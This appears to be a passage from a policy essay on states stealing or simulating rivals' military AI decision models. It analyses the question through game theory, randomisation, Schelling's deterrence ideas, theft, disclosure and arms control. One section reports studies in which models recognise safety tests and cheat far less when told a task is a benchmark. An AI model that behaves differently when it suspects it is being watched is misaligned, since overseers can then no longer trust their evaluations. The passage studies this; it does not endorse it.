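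Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found similarly wide gaps between models in targeting. Across 90 simulated crises, Llama-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how proprietary systems adapted for military use would behave. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may act differently from the versions they tested. A surrogate trained to imitate one particular rival ought to do better than another company's off-the-shelf model, but neither study tested such a surrogate.

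### A plausible Russia

A state might also use AI to play the people who make a rival's decisions. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University held a war game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform escorted by the Northern Fleet had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). ChatGPT was instructed to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation, and to choose a single national response each turn.

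When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block it and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude, released staged footage and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised this pattern of pressure just short of open conflict. The AI's moves split the NATO players, some of whom wanted to continue while others feared losing the public argument.

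The experts were less convinced by how rational the AI's Russia was. It never made a nuclear threat or acted disproportionately. One expert said Russia often treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which the AI mostly didn't do. Wolfe thinks this was partly because the instructions penalised escalation. The AI also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

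A surrogate with these habits would be most misleading on the question a blockading state most needed answered, which is whether Russia would back down in the strait. It would tend towards caution because its designers had rewarded caution. Other set-ups can err in the opposite direction. Jensen and colleagues describe a crisis simulation by Payne in which language models led opposing states. Under pressure, the models sometimes scaled back their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. A surrogate like that would have failed to predict Khrushchev's withdrawal of missiles from Cuba in 1962.

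In the Arctic game, the experts judged whether the AI's behaviour looked like Russia's. They could not check whether Russia would have done the same, because the crisis never happened, and Wolfe acknowledges that accuracy is inherently difficult to validate. Plausibility is useful for training officers, who need a believable opponent, but an admiral deciding whether to stop a tanker needs a correct prediction. A surrogate can be convincing on every turn and still be wrong about how Russia would respond to stopping the tanker.

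Old crises are a poor test because a language model's training data usually includes how they ended, and new crises are rare. A surrogate that is right only three times in four would still have about a one in eighteen chance of correctly predicting a rival's last ten decisions. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is right at least 98 percent of the time, as the harsher version of Chicken requires, a surrogate would have to make about 150 correct predictions in a row, and no two nuclear powers have had that many crises.

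Even developers find it difficult to predict their own models' behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, warns that ordinary test results may correspond poorly to what a model does in use. OpenAI instead takes real conversations from a recent release, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. On its alignment blog, it also describes an experiment testing whether outsiders could use 100,000 public conversations for the same purpose. One worry is that people now use AI differently from a few years ago, so old conversations may not bring out the same failures. A state with a stolen military model would be in a weaker position than either OpenAI or these outsiders, because nobody publishes what naval staffs ask such models during a crisis.

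### If the model suspects an exercise

A copy with exactly the right weights and instructions could still mislead its owner if it behaved differently in a rehearsal. Kovařík and colleagues assumed that it would not, but that assumption is getting harder to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognize tests. DeepSeek's models appear more often than any others in the Chinese army's procurement documents.

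A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to a simulator only if it changes what the model does. In a small experiment presented as tentative, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 percent. If the result holds up, a model can acquire this sensitivity from one version to the next.

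*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions pushed the results in opposite directions.

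The simulator can't assume that a copy which treats the rehearsal as a test will always be more peaceful than the real model. The copy of the naval staff's model may recommend an escort if it treats the blockade as a test of whether it would start a war, but a missile strike if it treats the blockade as a test of resolve. The rehearsal could still be a good guide if the fielded model also treated a real crisis as a possible test and responded in the same way. But only the rival can see what its fielded model does, so the simulator can't compare the two.

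### False confidence

Running a copy thousands of times can make its predictions look far more certain than they are. From the five thousand runs of the blockade, one could estimate the copy's true rate of ranking an armed escort first at 95 percent, give or take 0.6 of a percentage point. That margin covers only the randomness in the copy's answers, and leaves out missing instructions, wrong inputs, a recent update and officers who ignore the advice. The real chance that the blockaded state sends an escort could easily be 70 percent, and another five thousand runs would not reveal the difference.

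A few percentage points of error in estimating the copy's reliability can turn a good gamble into a bad one. Suppose a collision in Chicken is worth −97, and the blockading admirals believe that their copy is wrong one time in two hundred when it predicts yielding. Standing firm then seems to be worth 3.5 on average, compared with 3 for yielding. If the copy is really wrong one time in twenty, standing firm is worth −1.05. In trying to gain half a point, the admirals would lose about four, and they would have yielded if they had known the true error rate.

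A copy can cause the same mistake when it predicts peace. A state that trusts it may leave its ships in port or take its missiles off alert, and would then be less prepared for an attack than if it had never had a copy. States made confident errors of this kind long before AI. Khrushchev wrongly predicted that Kennedy would accept the missiles in Cuba, though the prediction fitted everything he had seen of Kennedy.

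## Can the simulated side protect itself by being unpredictable?

The copying errors described so far are accidental. A state that fears a rival has copied its decision system could also cause prediction errors deliberately, by making the system's choices partly random. Even an exact copy would then show only the probability of each action. This randomness protects secrets well, but it can destroy trust, and in a nuclear crisis it means accepting some risk of a war that nobody chose.

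### What a random draw hides

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot that picks each move a third of the time, and Alice can study the robot before she plays it. If she learns only the odds, she gains nothing, but if she can predict which move it will make, she wins every time. Bob could instead choose at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Knowing the odds is then enough for Alice to win, because the robot she studies plays its one move with certainty.

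A state therefore has to make the draw as late as it can and keep the result secret. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) adds that enemy intelligence must not see how the state records or communicates its choice, or any preparations that follow from it. If a navy draws its patrol areas at random in January and ships fuel to them in February, an enemy that sees the shipments can probably work out where it will patrol. A state that uses software for the draw must also protect the seed, the starting number from which most programs calculate their random numbers. A thief who has the seed as well as the model can often reproduce the draw.

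In the guessing game, a defender who picks between the two sites at random with equal odds is fully protected against prediction, even by a perfect copy, as long as the result of the draw stays secret.

Standing firm half the time, at random, also makes a copy useless in Chicken, but a side that knows about the copy has no reason to do this. If the simulated side stands firm with any probability q above one half, the simulator does better by yielding, and the simulated side then gets an average payoff of 3 + q. Because this payoff rises with q, the simulated side does best by visibly standing firm every time, as with exact-choice simulation. Schelling makes the same point about all games that mix conflict with common interest, in which a player often wants its opponent to predict it correctly.

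Randomizing becomes useful again in Chicken if the simulator might not check its copy. Suppose a collision is worth −97. A simulator that checks will yield to any system that stands firm more than 1 percent of the time. Against that simulator, a system that stands firm 2 percent of the time gives its owner an average payoff of 3.02, and one that always stands firm gives 4. But if the simulator charges ahead without checking more than 1 percent of the time, the 2 percent system is better, because it will probably yield and avoid a collision.

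### How randomness destroys trust

Exact-choice simulation could bring both sides' payoffs close to 25 in the stand-down game. Kovařík and colleagues show that probability simulation does not provide this benefit, using a game with the same form but slightly different payoffs. If the simulator relies on the other side and the simulated side reciprocates, each gets 20. If the simulated side exploits that reliance, it gets 100 and the simulator gets −100. If the simulator hedges, both get 0. Simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by 2.

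Suppose the simulated side has a system that always reciprocates, and its engineers consider a version that exploits one time in a hundred. A simulator that learns these odds still expects 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8 from relying, so it relies. The simulated side's average rises from 20 to 20.8. The engineers can repeat this argument until the system reciprocates only 85 percent of the time. At that point, relying brings the simulator an average of 2, which just offsets the payoff it gives up to look.

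The simulated side can go further. Once the simulator has looked, it has lost the 2 whatever it does next, so it will rely as long as relying is worth more than zero. Relying stays above zero until the rate falls to 100/120, or 83.3 percent. At that rate, the simulated side would average 33.3, while the simulator would average zero from relying and −2 overall.

A simulator that foresees this doesn't run the simulation. It hedges instead, because the simulated side would exploit blind reliance. Both sides then get 0, even though the engineers improved their side's payoff at every step. With exact-choice simulation, the engineers would have had no reason to start making these changes, because a simulator that ran the simulation would have foreseen each exploitation and hedged only in those cases.

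Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every game where the simulated side sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, probability simulation adds no equilibrium that both sides prefer to all the ordinary ones. They assume the simulated side never picks a response when another would be better for both. The simulated side can plan to respond harshly to every move except the one it wants. For that move, it can offer just enough to match what the simulator could secure anyway, so the simulator gains nothing by simulating.

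Many crises fit this description. A naval staff sees whether the blockading fleet has stopped a tanker before deciding how to respond, and an army can usually see whether the troops across the border have left.

Probability simulation is also worse at removing bad equilibria. In Brams and Kilgour's version of the Cuban missile crisis, the equilibrium in which both sides averaged 2.5 disappeared when the Americans could simulate the Soviets' exact choice for a small loss of payoff. If the Americans could learn only the odds, that equilibrium would survive, because they would already expect those odds.

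### When partial trust helps

The collapse can be avoided if the simulator can trust its rival a little. In the same paper's example, an investor secretly registers her business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks, which reduces her profit but also limits what a dishonest partner can steal. Similarly, a state at a tense border might pull back most of its troops and hide a reserve nearby.

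| Simulator's choice | Simulated side reciprocates | Simulated side exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | -100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | -25, 25 |
| Hedge | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the probability that the simulated side reciprocates. Full trust gives the simulator an average payoff of 20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100, and partial trust gives it 10p − 25(1 − p) = 35p − 25. These are equal when 85p = 75, so p is 88.2 percent. If the engineers let p fall below that, the simulator switches to partial trust, and the simulated side's average drops from about 29 to 12. So they stop at 88.2 percent, where the simulator still averages 5.9 before the deduction for looking.

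The simulator also needs a reason to simulate, and the simulated side provides one by occasionally fielding a system that always exploits. If simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by 2, the simulated side fields this system 8 percent of the time in equilibrium. The simulator runs the simulation 31 percent of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without checking. The simulator's average payoff is 3.4 and the simulated side's is 17.2. Both would get zero if simulation were unavailable.

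This works only if partial trust cuts the risk by more than it cuts the benefit. Payoffs of 10 and −50 would just be half those of full trust, so the threshold would fall back to 83.3 percent. The simulated side must also gain enough from full trust to want to keep it. And its system must be unable to tell full trust from partial trust, which is hard to achieve at a border that satellites photograph every day. If the rival can see the hidden reserve, the exception no longer applies.

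Kovařík and colleagues found another exception, in which two sides must agree on a plan as well as trust each other. Suppose there are two possible ceasefire lines and each side prefers a different one. If the simulated side usually deploys a system that seeks the simulator's preferred line and sometimes one that seeks its own, the simulator has a reason to simulate, and for some payoffs both sides gain. As with exact-choice simulation, no one knows a quick way to tell for every large game whether simulation would help.

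When cooperation depends on a secret, both sides do better if the result of the random draw stays hidden. In the earlier submarine example, the deal to scrap land-based missiles failed because one state could run the AI that chose the other's patrol areas. If that AI draws each area at random from a thousand, running it reveals only that every area is equally likely. An attack would almost certainly miss, so the deal survives.

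A state can therefore be open about its intentions while choosing its positions at random. Schelling describes this in limited war, where a government may want its enemy to understand the limits it will observe but still vary its air sorties at random within them.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Chance can also protect the simulated side by making it dangerous to provoke. If a state threatens nuclear war over a stopped tanker, its rival may not believe it would choose to carry out the threat. Schelling's answer was a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the state creates a real risk of war that it can't fully control. The rival then has to decide whether the gain is worth that risk.

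Suppose the blockading state gains 10 from stopping another tanker if no war follows and loses 1,000 if one does, and the probability of war is π. Stopping the tanker then brings 10(1 − π) − 1,000π on average, which is negative when π is above 10/1,010, or just under 1 percent. Above that threshold, the blockading state does better by letting the tanker through, even if it can learn the exact odds from its copy.

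Schelling even wanted the rival to know the odds. He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner tells the Soviet Union the probability and proves that nobody can stop the box until Moscow meets the owner's demands. Convincing a rival that such a machine works would normally be difficult, but giving the rival a copy of the decision system would make it easier.

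Unpredictability can protect a government only if the final decision is outside its control. If the government says only that it might retaliate, and keeps the choice for itself, its rival will guess that it would prefer not to retaliate. Attaching a random device to a model has the same problem if officers can overrule the model.

Threatening a small chance of war can be better than threatening certain war because threats sometimes fail. Suppose the blockaded state values stopping the probes at 10 and war at −1,000, and one rival in five would probe regardless. A threat of certain war is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192. A threat of a 1 percent chance of war deters the same rivals and is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 6.

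Chance also deals with a weakness of fixed red lines. If the copy shows that the blockaded state will fire only when it loses a warship, the blockading fleet can do anything short of that. Strategists call such gradual encroachment salami tactics. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives the example of a child who is told to stay out of the water, but sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then starts to wade. Where a state can't build a reliable trip-wire, he suggests, "an occasional booby trap placed at random" may serve much the same purpose.

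A lower chance of war can deter a smaller step, about 0.1 percent for a step that gains the rival only 1. Ten such steps carry a total risk of about 1 percent, the same as one step worth 10, so the rival gains nothing by splitting a large step into small ones.

If the threat doesn't deter, though, the risk accumulates. If each probe carries a 1 percent chance of war, the chance of a war after a hundred probes is 63 percent. A state that has got away with fifty probes may conclude that the danger was never real. Schelling compares this to surviving Russian roulette and deciding the game is safe.

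### Do human officers make a system unpredictable?

A government may not need to randomize its decisions deliberately to be unpredictable. Schelling calls even a well-run government an "imperfect decision system", because its choice in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and who holds delegated authority. Nobody, including the government itself, can work all that out in advance. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott add that a leader in full control of nuclear weapons may still use them out of emotion or bias, even when this is irrational. On their account, a state that leaves the decision to a human already makes a threat that leaves something to chance.

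In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and didn't report the warning up the chain of command. Someone with a copy of the warning software could have predicted the alarm but not Petrov's response.

Still, a leader's decisions can be hard to predict from the software without being random. A roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's work in the security studies forum RJISSF argues that because so much depends on individual leaders, analysts should scrutinise their "every tic and tendency". McDermott (2026) finds that psychological biases are widespread among leaders and challenge the usual assumptions about rationality and strategic stability. An irrational leader may still be quite predictable to someone who knows the leader's biases. In the guessing game, an admiral who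 chooses patrol areas by instinct is likely to fall into habits, and would hide the submarines better by rolling dice.

People may also defer to the machine. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) warn that the next officer in Petrov's position may simply trust the computer. Shanahan thinks this tendency, known as automation bias, is strongest when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose officers follow the model's advice 80 percent of the time in a slow dispute and 98 percent of the time when missiles may be on their way. A rival with an accurate copy of the model would then predict the whole system best when the danger is greatest. Human approval would therefore protect the blockaded state better in a long dispute over tankers than in a launch decision.

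Human bias can also get into the machine. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. According to an American intelligence review that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, this contributed to the Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983. The officers reading the program's output probably shared those fears, so they were poorly placed to correct it.

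### Changing the model

A military could also replace its model often, so that stolen copies go out of date. This resembles Bob's choice among three fixed robots. Frequent replacement works only until a rival gets the current model, whereas a secret random draw works even against a perfect copy. But stealing a new model every month is hard, and frequent changes would at least make the rival doubt its predictions.

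Replacing the model would also make its owner less sure of it. Staff learn from experience where a model tends to go wrong, and they have to learn again after each replacement. In the small experiment on two versions of Claude Fable, a single added line changed the newer model's behaviour far more than the older one's, which suggests that some of the differences between models would surprise staff. Shanahan considers unpredictable behaviour especially dangerous in nuclear operations, where the standard of reliability is absolute. A state that changed its model purely to confuse a rival would give up some of that reliability, perhaps without knowing how much.

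The rival's doubts can also be dangerous. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if they believe that standing still will keep them safe. They come to believe it over time, as they stay back and nobody shoots. A new model has no such record. If the rival starts to think that an attack may come whatever it does, it has a reason to strike first, and it can't look to its copy for reassurance because the copy no longer matches the system in service.

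Unpredictability hurts a state most when its decision system is peaceful. If a naval staff's model reliably recommends restraint unless the other side opens fire, the state benefits from letting its rival confirm this, and changing the model every month makes that harder. The state could keep its use-of-force model stable and change the models that route its ships.

### Should a state add chance on purpose?

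The case for being unpredictable in nuclear command rests on credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a related idea on 800 members of the British public. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would. Those who read about the computer rated the chance of nuclear use after a NATO attack 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed such an attack, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read that Putin would decide.

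The researchers then toned down the wording and repeated the experiment on about 1,060 more members of the public and 117 members of Parliament. They describe the evidence across all three studies as "somewhat inconsistent". The experiments give some support to the idea that taking the decision away from a person makes a threat more believable. But they tested an automatic response, not a random one, so they don't show how people would react to a machine with a known 1 percent chance of starting a war.

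Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend such systems, mainly because of the risk of accidents. Militaries have almost no data from real nuclear wars for training or testing them. Automation has failed even with far more data and much lower stakes, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2010 stock market "flash crash". If a machine also started wars at random, its engineers couldn't easily tell a malfunction from an unlucky draw, and they might not notice if an intruder tampered with the odds.

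Schelling recognised the danger of accidents, and compares a device that can start a war to a watchdog that may bite passers-by as well as trespassers. If the device has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake, the chance that it does so within fifty years is about 5 percent. The state runs that risk even when nobody is threatening it.

The state would also gain little, because it largely has this deterrent already. Schelling argues that when forces go on alert in a crisis, the risk of accidental war rises whether or not either government wants it to, and that this deters both. A rival can't remove that risk by copying one model, since much of it comes from false alarms, misunderstandings and local commanders. A rival might overlook the risk if its simulations made it too confident, but reminding it that crises can get out of hand would be much safer than building a machine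 to ensure that they can.

Deliberately leaving launch decisions to chance would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Shanahan reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans". If a random draw launched a missile, the person responsible would presumably be whoever had set the odds, perhaps years earlier and knowing nothing about the crisis. Under the law of war, commanders are expected to judge an attack by what they know at the time, including the likely harm to civilians, but nobody would have made that judgement about a randomly triggered launch.

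The legal problem mostly disappears when chance decides where forces go instead of whether they attack. A commander can approve six patrol routes as safe and lawful and let a random draw pick one each night. The commander is still responsible for all six, and an unlucky draw wastes some fuel or leads to a missed contact. Conventional forces make many decisions of this kind, including when convoys leave and which bases aircraft use. The commander still has to leave some routes out of the draw, such as those that head toward a rival's coast, because the rival can't tell that the route was chosen at random.

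## Would states steal, shield or disclose their models?

A government that fears being simulated can randomise its choices, keep its models secret or let its rival examine them. It must also decide whether to steal the rival's models. The best choice depends on the game the two states are playing and on whether both know that one has a copy of the other's model.

### Who gains if simulation is easy?

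The table lists the payoffs from earlier sections, assuming that the copy is always right, reveals the exact choice and barely reduces the simulator's payoff. In the known version of Chicken, the simulator always runs the copy. In the secret version of the stand-down game, the simulated side intends to reciprocate four times in five.

| Game | Copy | Simulator's average, without and with a copy | Simulated side's average, without and with a copy | Who wants simulation cheap | Who wants it costly |
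|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-down game | Known | 0, 25 | 0, 25 | Both | Neither |
| Stand-down game | Secret | 0, 20 | 0, 20 | Both | Neither |
| Chicken, collision worth 1 | Known | 2.5, 2 | 2.5, 4 | Simulated side | Simulator |
| Chicken, collision worth 1 | Secret | 2.5, 3 | 2.5, 3 | Both | Neither |
| Chicken, collision worth −97 | Known | 2.99, 2 | 2.99, 4 | Simulated side | Simulator |
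| Chicken, collision worth −97 | Secret | 2.99, 3.98 | 2.99, 2.02 | Simulator | Simulated side |
| Guessing game | Known | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | Simulator | Simulated side |
| Guessing game | Secret | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | Simulator | Simulated side |

In the rows for secret copies, the simulated side can't act on its interest, because it doesn't know that the copy exists.

A state can gain by being openly readable in both the stand-down game and Chicken, so it should be willing to give its rival a copy of its model without asking for anything in return. In Chicken, the rival would rather not take the copy, so two states would each try to give the other their own model and refuse to look at the one they were offered.

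The gain from stealing a model is how much more the thief gets than if its rival had shared the model openly. In the stand-down game that gain is negative, since a secret copy brings the thief 20 and a copy the rival knows about brings 25, so the thief would do better to confess. In Chicken, secrecy is worth 1 to the thief, or 1.98 if the payoff for a collision is −97. In the guessing game, secrecy is worth everything the thief could win, because a defender who knows about the copy can choose between the sites by a late, hidden random draw, which returns the thief's average payoff to zero.

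Although payoffs in different games aren't on the same scale, it is fairly clear that secret theft brings the largest gains where the two sides' interests conflict most. An intelligence service following this logic would try to steal the model that routes submarines and ignore the one that drafts ceasefire terms. In practice, it may get both at once if the rival has built them on the same base model and keeps them on the same network.

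### Should a thief admit to having a copy?

Armed forces faced a similar choice long before AI. Some weapons and sensors work only while the other side doesn't know about them, and Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study when states reveal them. A state can't impress a rival with a capability it keeps secret, but revealing it lets the rival prepare countermeasures. They conclude that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it or if the rival may be unable to counter it.

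A stolen copy does badly on the second test because the rival can counter it by changing the model. It does better on the first if the thief still has access to the network and could steal the next version too. Revealing a new missile usually strengthens a state's position, but in Chicken, revealing a copy gives the rival the first-mover advantage.

A crisis may give a state reason to disclose its model. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to avoid having to use force, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The blockading state could tell its rival privately that it expects a missile strike if a warship sinks, and propose rules to keep the warships apart. It would probably lose the copy, but it might avoid the clash it had been saving the copy for.

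The owner of a stubborn system has the opposite problem, because it gains only if its rival knows the system is stubborn. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but doesn't announce it in time. A state that trained its naval model never to yield and then kept the model secret would make the same mistake.

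### How protecting a model can look like a threat

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Weapons are the usual example, but models could also create a security dilemma. A state that moves its models to an isolated network and begins changing them every few weeks may be guarding against theft, but it would do the same if it were planning a surprise attack.

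A state that hides its models looks more alarming when few peaceful states do the same. Suppose one rival in ten is planning an attack and would hide its models first. If half of all peaceful rivals also hide theirs, seeing a rival do so raises the chance that it is planning an attack from 10 to 18 percent. If only one peaceful rival in ten does, the chance rises to 53 percent. Strict protection is therefore least threatening as a peacetime routine and most threatening when a state introduces it during a dispute.

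In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to help companies protect their most advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". Two paragraphs later, he told the intelligence agencies to prioritise "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" and their uses where these threaten the United States. The memorandum doesn't mention stealing models, and much of this collection is probably reading papers and procurement notices. But a Chinese official who read both paragraphs would have a good reason to protect China's models better, and American officials would then have to judge what China was hiding.

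Fear of theft can do harm even if nobody has stolen anything. In the bargaining example, a false rumour led a cautious state to harden its red lines and made war certain. Chicken is even more sensitive to suspicion. If a collision is worth −97 and neither side has a copy of the other's system, each side does equally well on average by standing firm or yielding, and each stands firm one time in a hundred. If one state comes to suspect, however faintly, that its rival can run its system and would yield to a stubborn one, it does better by always standing firm. If the suspicion is wrong, the rival still stands firm one time in a hundred, so the chance of a collision rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred.

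No government would rewrite its fleet's orders over a faint suspicion that its model had been stolen. If it did order the fleet to yield less often, a rival that noticed the change would yield more often. Still, the danger can rise even if neither side does anything aggressive, and the rival can't easily prove that it hasn't stolen the model.

### What to do about a stolen model

The simplest response to a discovered theft is to say nothing. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models two states that spy on each other. In each round, each side's intelligence officer chooses how aggressively to spy, and the other government is more likely to discover aggressive spying. A government that discovers spying can expose it, which ends the game for both states, or let it continue and keep its own spies in place.

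In bin Oslan and Johnson's model, governments tolerate spying up to an unspoken limit. States that gain more from good relations have more to lose by exposing each other's spying, so they expect friendly states to keep such secrets more often than hostile ones. Between hostile states, even a small transgression can cause a breakdown. Bin Oslan and Johnson also cite Carson's earlier work, which holds that states stop ignoring covert activity when it substantially changes the strategic balance. Stealing a model that helps a navy decide when to fire would seem to have that effect.

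A state can replace the model, though certifying a new one may take more than a year. Rewriting the model's instructions is much faster and can change its advice a great deal, as Elbaum and Panter's war game showed. But the owner would then be fielding a system that it hadn't tested either.

Meanwhile, the state could return the decisions to people. A copy of the model would be little help in predicting officers who no longer read its advice. But the staff would work more slowly, and if the thief had planned to strike before the fleet could sail, the delay would give it more time to do so.

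Raising the alert level protects against that kind of attack, but the thief will see it. A thief that had been using its copy only for reassurance would then face an alert that the copy hadn't predicted. It might also guess the reason and realize that its copy wouldn't stay accurate.

Public accusation has a recent precedent, though it did not involve a military decision model. In April 2026 the Trump administration accused China-backed groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) suggested the accusation could complicate Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. Trump and Xi still reached their agreement on human involvement in November, so the accusation did not end diplomacy on military AI.

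An accusation also tells the thief that its simulation is no longer secret. In the harsher version of Chicken, that would raise the simulated side's payoff from 2.02 to 4, provided it made its system stubborn and the thief could see the change. A state in such a contest might therefore announce the theft and leave its system open to another. In the guessing game, it should change its system quickly and not reveal that it knows about the theft.

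### The rush to use a copy before it expires

A thief that learns its copy will soon be useless is like the declining state in Fearon's theory. In the earlier example, the strait was worth 100 a year and 1,000 in all, because each year's income was worth 90 percent of the previous year's. Suppose the copy raises the thief's chance of winning a war from 50 to 75 percent, but the rival will install a new model next year. If war would cost the thief 100, attacking now is worth 0.75 × 1,000 − 100 = 650.

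Once the new model is in place, the two sides are equal again and would presumably share the income, an arrangement worth 500 to the thief. Even if the rival gave up all of this year's income to delay an attack until then, waiting would bring the thief only 100 + 0.9 × 500 = 550. The thief does better by attacking unless its losses from war would exceed 200. Losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than that, but those from a short naval war might not exceed it.

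The owner can avoid creating this deadline by replacing the model without warning, but the thief will then go on trusting an outdated copy. If the old model would have yielded and the new one stands firm, the thief may stand firm as well and cause a conflict. The least dangerous course is probably to replace the model quietly and reveal the theft on the day the new one enters service, so that the thief is neither pressed to act while its copy is still accurate nor misled by it afterwards.

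### Planting a false copy

A state could also arrange for its rival to steal the wrong model, much as double agents have long passed on false reports. During the Second World War, the Serbian Duško Popov worked for German military intelligence while feeding it false information on behalf of the British.

*Strategic Leaks in First-Price Auctions and Tacit Collusion* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2021) analyzes how the possibility of a double agent affects the value of spying in an auction. Two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays that bid. One of them has a spy who reports the other's bid in advance, but there is some chance that the spy really works for the other bidder.

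Suppose each bidder is equally likely to value the item at 100 or at nothing. If the spy is certain to be honest, the spied-on bidder offers zero, since a rival who wanted the item would match any higher offer. A double agent working for the spied-on bidder also reports a bid of zero, as an honest spy would, and that bidder may then secretly offer more. The spying bidder therefore learns nothing from the report, and a bidder who wants the item must sometimes offer more than zero to be safe. The table applies their formulas.

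| Spy | Spying bidder's average | Spied-on bidder's average | Seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Certainly honest | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 20% chance of a double agent | 45 | 29 | 1 |
| 50% chance of a double agent | 37.5 | 31.25 | 6.25 |

The risk of a double agent lowers the value of spying even when the spy is honest. Fan and colleagues find other equilibria, and in all of them the spying bidder does worse than with a reliable spy but better than with no spy. They also find that both bidders gain from the arrangement at the seller's expense. That result probably doesn't carry over to two states in a crisis, because there is no seller to bear the loss.

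In the guessing game, the possibility that a stolen copy may have been planted lowers its value just as any other source of error does. A 20% chance that the copy points to the wrong site cuts the attacker's average payoff from 1 to 0.6, and a 50% chance cuts it to zero.

The other two games differ sharply in how much a thief can doubt its copy and still rely on it. Suppose the copy is peaceful, but the thief sees a 5 percent chance that it is a plant and that the real system is not peaceful. In the stand-down game, relying on the copy is still worth 0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 100 = 18.75. In Chicken with a collision worth −97, the same doubt makes yielding the better choice. A small risk of plants would therefore stop a thief from using copies to win concessions, but not from using them for reassurance.

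A state that often planted false copies would also lose the reassurance that a peaceful copy provides. In the stand-down game, the simulator stops relying on a peaceful copy once the chance that it was planted passes 20 percent. A false model of patrol routes would waste a thief's time, but one that showed a stubborn navy yielding could persuade the thief to stand firm and start the war the owner wanted to avoid.

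### Showing a rival the real model

A state might choose to disclose its use-of-force model, since it sometimes benefits when others can predict its decisions. Disclosure would face the same obstacles as arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that any agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

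In their model, a state that has promised not to arm will keep the promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance, and G is the advantage of having new weapons over being caught and punished. The cost of arming is k, and δ is the weight the state puts on the next period. The left side is the reward the state risks losing, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

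Swapping one model for another fails this test badly because it is quick, costs little, and satellites couldn't see it. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about cyber weapons, which they expect to be much harder than warships to limit without inspections. To check for a swap, inspectors would have to look inside the naval staff's computers, where they might also find the submarine routes.

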